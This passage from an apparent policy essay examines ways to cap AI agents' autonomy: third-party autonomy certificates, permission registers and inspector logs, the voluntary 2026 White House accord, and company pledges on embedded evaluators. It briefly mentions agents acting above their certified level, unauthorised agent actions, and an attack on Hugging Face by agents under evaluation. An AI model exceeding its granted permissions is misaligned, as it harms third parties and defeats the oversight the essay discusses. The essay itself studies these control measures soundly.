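*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third party certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The five levels describe what the user does: operate the agent, collaborate with it, advise it, approve its actions when it asks, or only observe. The third party could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a business.

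The developer of the agent applies in three steps:

1. It prepares an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher.
2. It gives the certifying body a working copy of the agent, which the body tests in private.
3. If the agent behaves as the case claims, the body issues a certificate for that level. If it doesn't, the developer must revise the agent, the case or both.

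The paper suggests testing an agent with a person or another AI system standing by to help. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the helper does a little more in each further round, first approving actions, then giving advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed to reach that rate.

A certificate applies to one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. If the developer changes any of these, it must apply again, though the body can review small changes faster. This would suit an autonomy limit well, because the risk of a permission can depend on which model has it, as Chen's tests suggest. It would also create a lot of work. A company that changed the model behind each of its 40 certified agents three times a year would need 120 renewals a year.

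The paper separates autonomy from what it calls agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that does sums in the background all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but can do hardly any harm. An autonomy level alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. The certificate partly makes up for this by listing the agent's tools, but a company that wanted to cap total risk would still have to weigh each certificate.

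The certifying body examines the agent before it starts work, so it has no running count of errors and no means of stopping an agent that works above its certified level. The proposal covers issuing and renewing certificates but doesn't say how to enforce them. Other companies could possibly do so, because the developer keeps the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and their agents can read it. For example, a payment company could refuse transfers requested by an agent without a certificate for acting alone. This would work even if the agent's owner ignored its own limits.

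Like Weber and Taneja's promotion test, a certificate gives no information about the other 39. But a body that issued certificates for a whole industry could also limit how many it gave one company in a quarter, which would be a grant cap run by an outsider.

### Regulators

Regulators answer to legislators and the courts, so they have the best claim to set targets for harm to strangers. In aviation, car safety and nuclear power they can also enforce a limit, because a company needs a certificate, an exemption or a licence change before it can go ahead. A company needs no such approval to give an AI system autonomy. An employee can do it by editing a permissions file, without regulators knowing.

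A law would have to create the gate or rely on reports instead. It could require a company to keep a register of the permissions that let agents act alone outside the company's own systems, along with logs that inspectors could examine later. Inspectors would still learn of many failures late, as the Australian agency did with OpenAI's breach. But they could see who had granted the permission and under what limit, and could penalise a company that had raised the limit after exceeding it.

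The law need not apply to every agent. A company can set its own budget for an agent that only suggests tags for internal documents, because the company bears the consequences of the agent's errors. An official target makes more sense for an agent that can move money between strangers' accounts or run commands on other people's servers. A regulator that tried to approve every permission in between would face the same staff shortage as the evaluators and have far more companies to cover.

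The United States has so far relied on promises from AI companies. In late September 2026 President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC. He has praised the industry for policing itself and signalled that he will let it continue to do so. A company that ignores the accord may be embarrassed, but the accord gives nobody the power to withdraw an agent's permissions.

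### What the promises of 2026 limit

The promises that AI companies made in the autumn of 2026 are easy to mistake for limits on autonomy. They mostly govern something else:

| Step | What it governs | Effect on agents' permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The September call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a slower pace | Development of advanced models | None for agents already at work |
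| Pledges by Amodei and Altman to embed evaluators | Who may examine the companies' work | None directly |
| The auditor clause of the White House accord | Voluntary partnership with an outside auditor or evaluator | None directly |
| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Access, and published risk assessments | None directly |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | A first phase of embedded assessments | None directly |
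| Autonomy certificates, still a proposal | The highest level at which one agent may operate | A ceiling for that agent |

Slowing development would postpone the next model but leave agents' current permissions unchanged. Companies could keep giving existing models more authority, and might do more of this if they had no new model to wait for. Delaying a public release protects outside customers but still lets the developer use the model internally. A limit on public releases would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents that OpenAI was evaluating.

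An autonomy limit has the opposite problem. A company could make no new grants for a year while it trained a much stronger model, then give that model the 40 permissions already in force. The register would show no change. The limit would hold only if the company treated a new model as a new grant, as the certificate scheme does, and counted it against the cap.

Embedded evaluators could make either kind of limit more credible by checking that a company keeps to it. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. If Anthropic had also published a target for unauthorised actions and a rule for what happens when its agents exceed it, METR's staff could report whether the company had followed the rule. Without a published rule, they can report risks but can't say that anyone has broken a promise about autonomy.

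A company that freezes alone may lose ground to its rivals. After the billing agent's bad week, the company had to find two people to approve refunds, while a competitor with the same hidden fault and no budget would not have had to, and could have gone on moving work to its agents. The director in the forum thread names competition as one reason freezes collapse, and a company that gives evaluators fuller access than its rivals do takes a similar risk with its secrets. Paired pledges such as Amodei's and Altman's reduce the disadvantage only if both sides carry them out equally, and Mowshowitz's reading is that this has not yet happened. A legal limit would bind every company within the regulator's reach but leave them at the same disadvantage to companies outside it.
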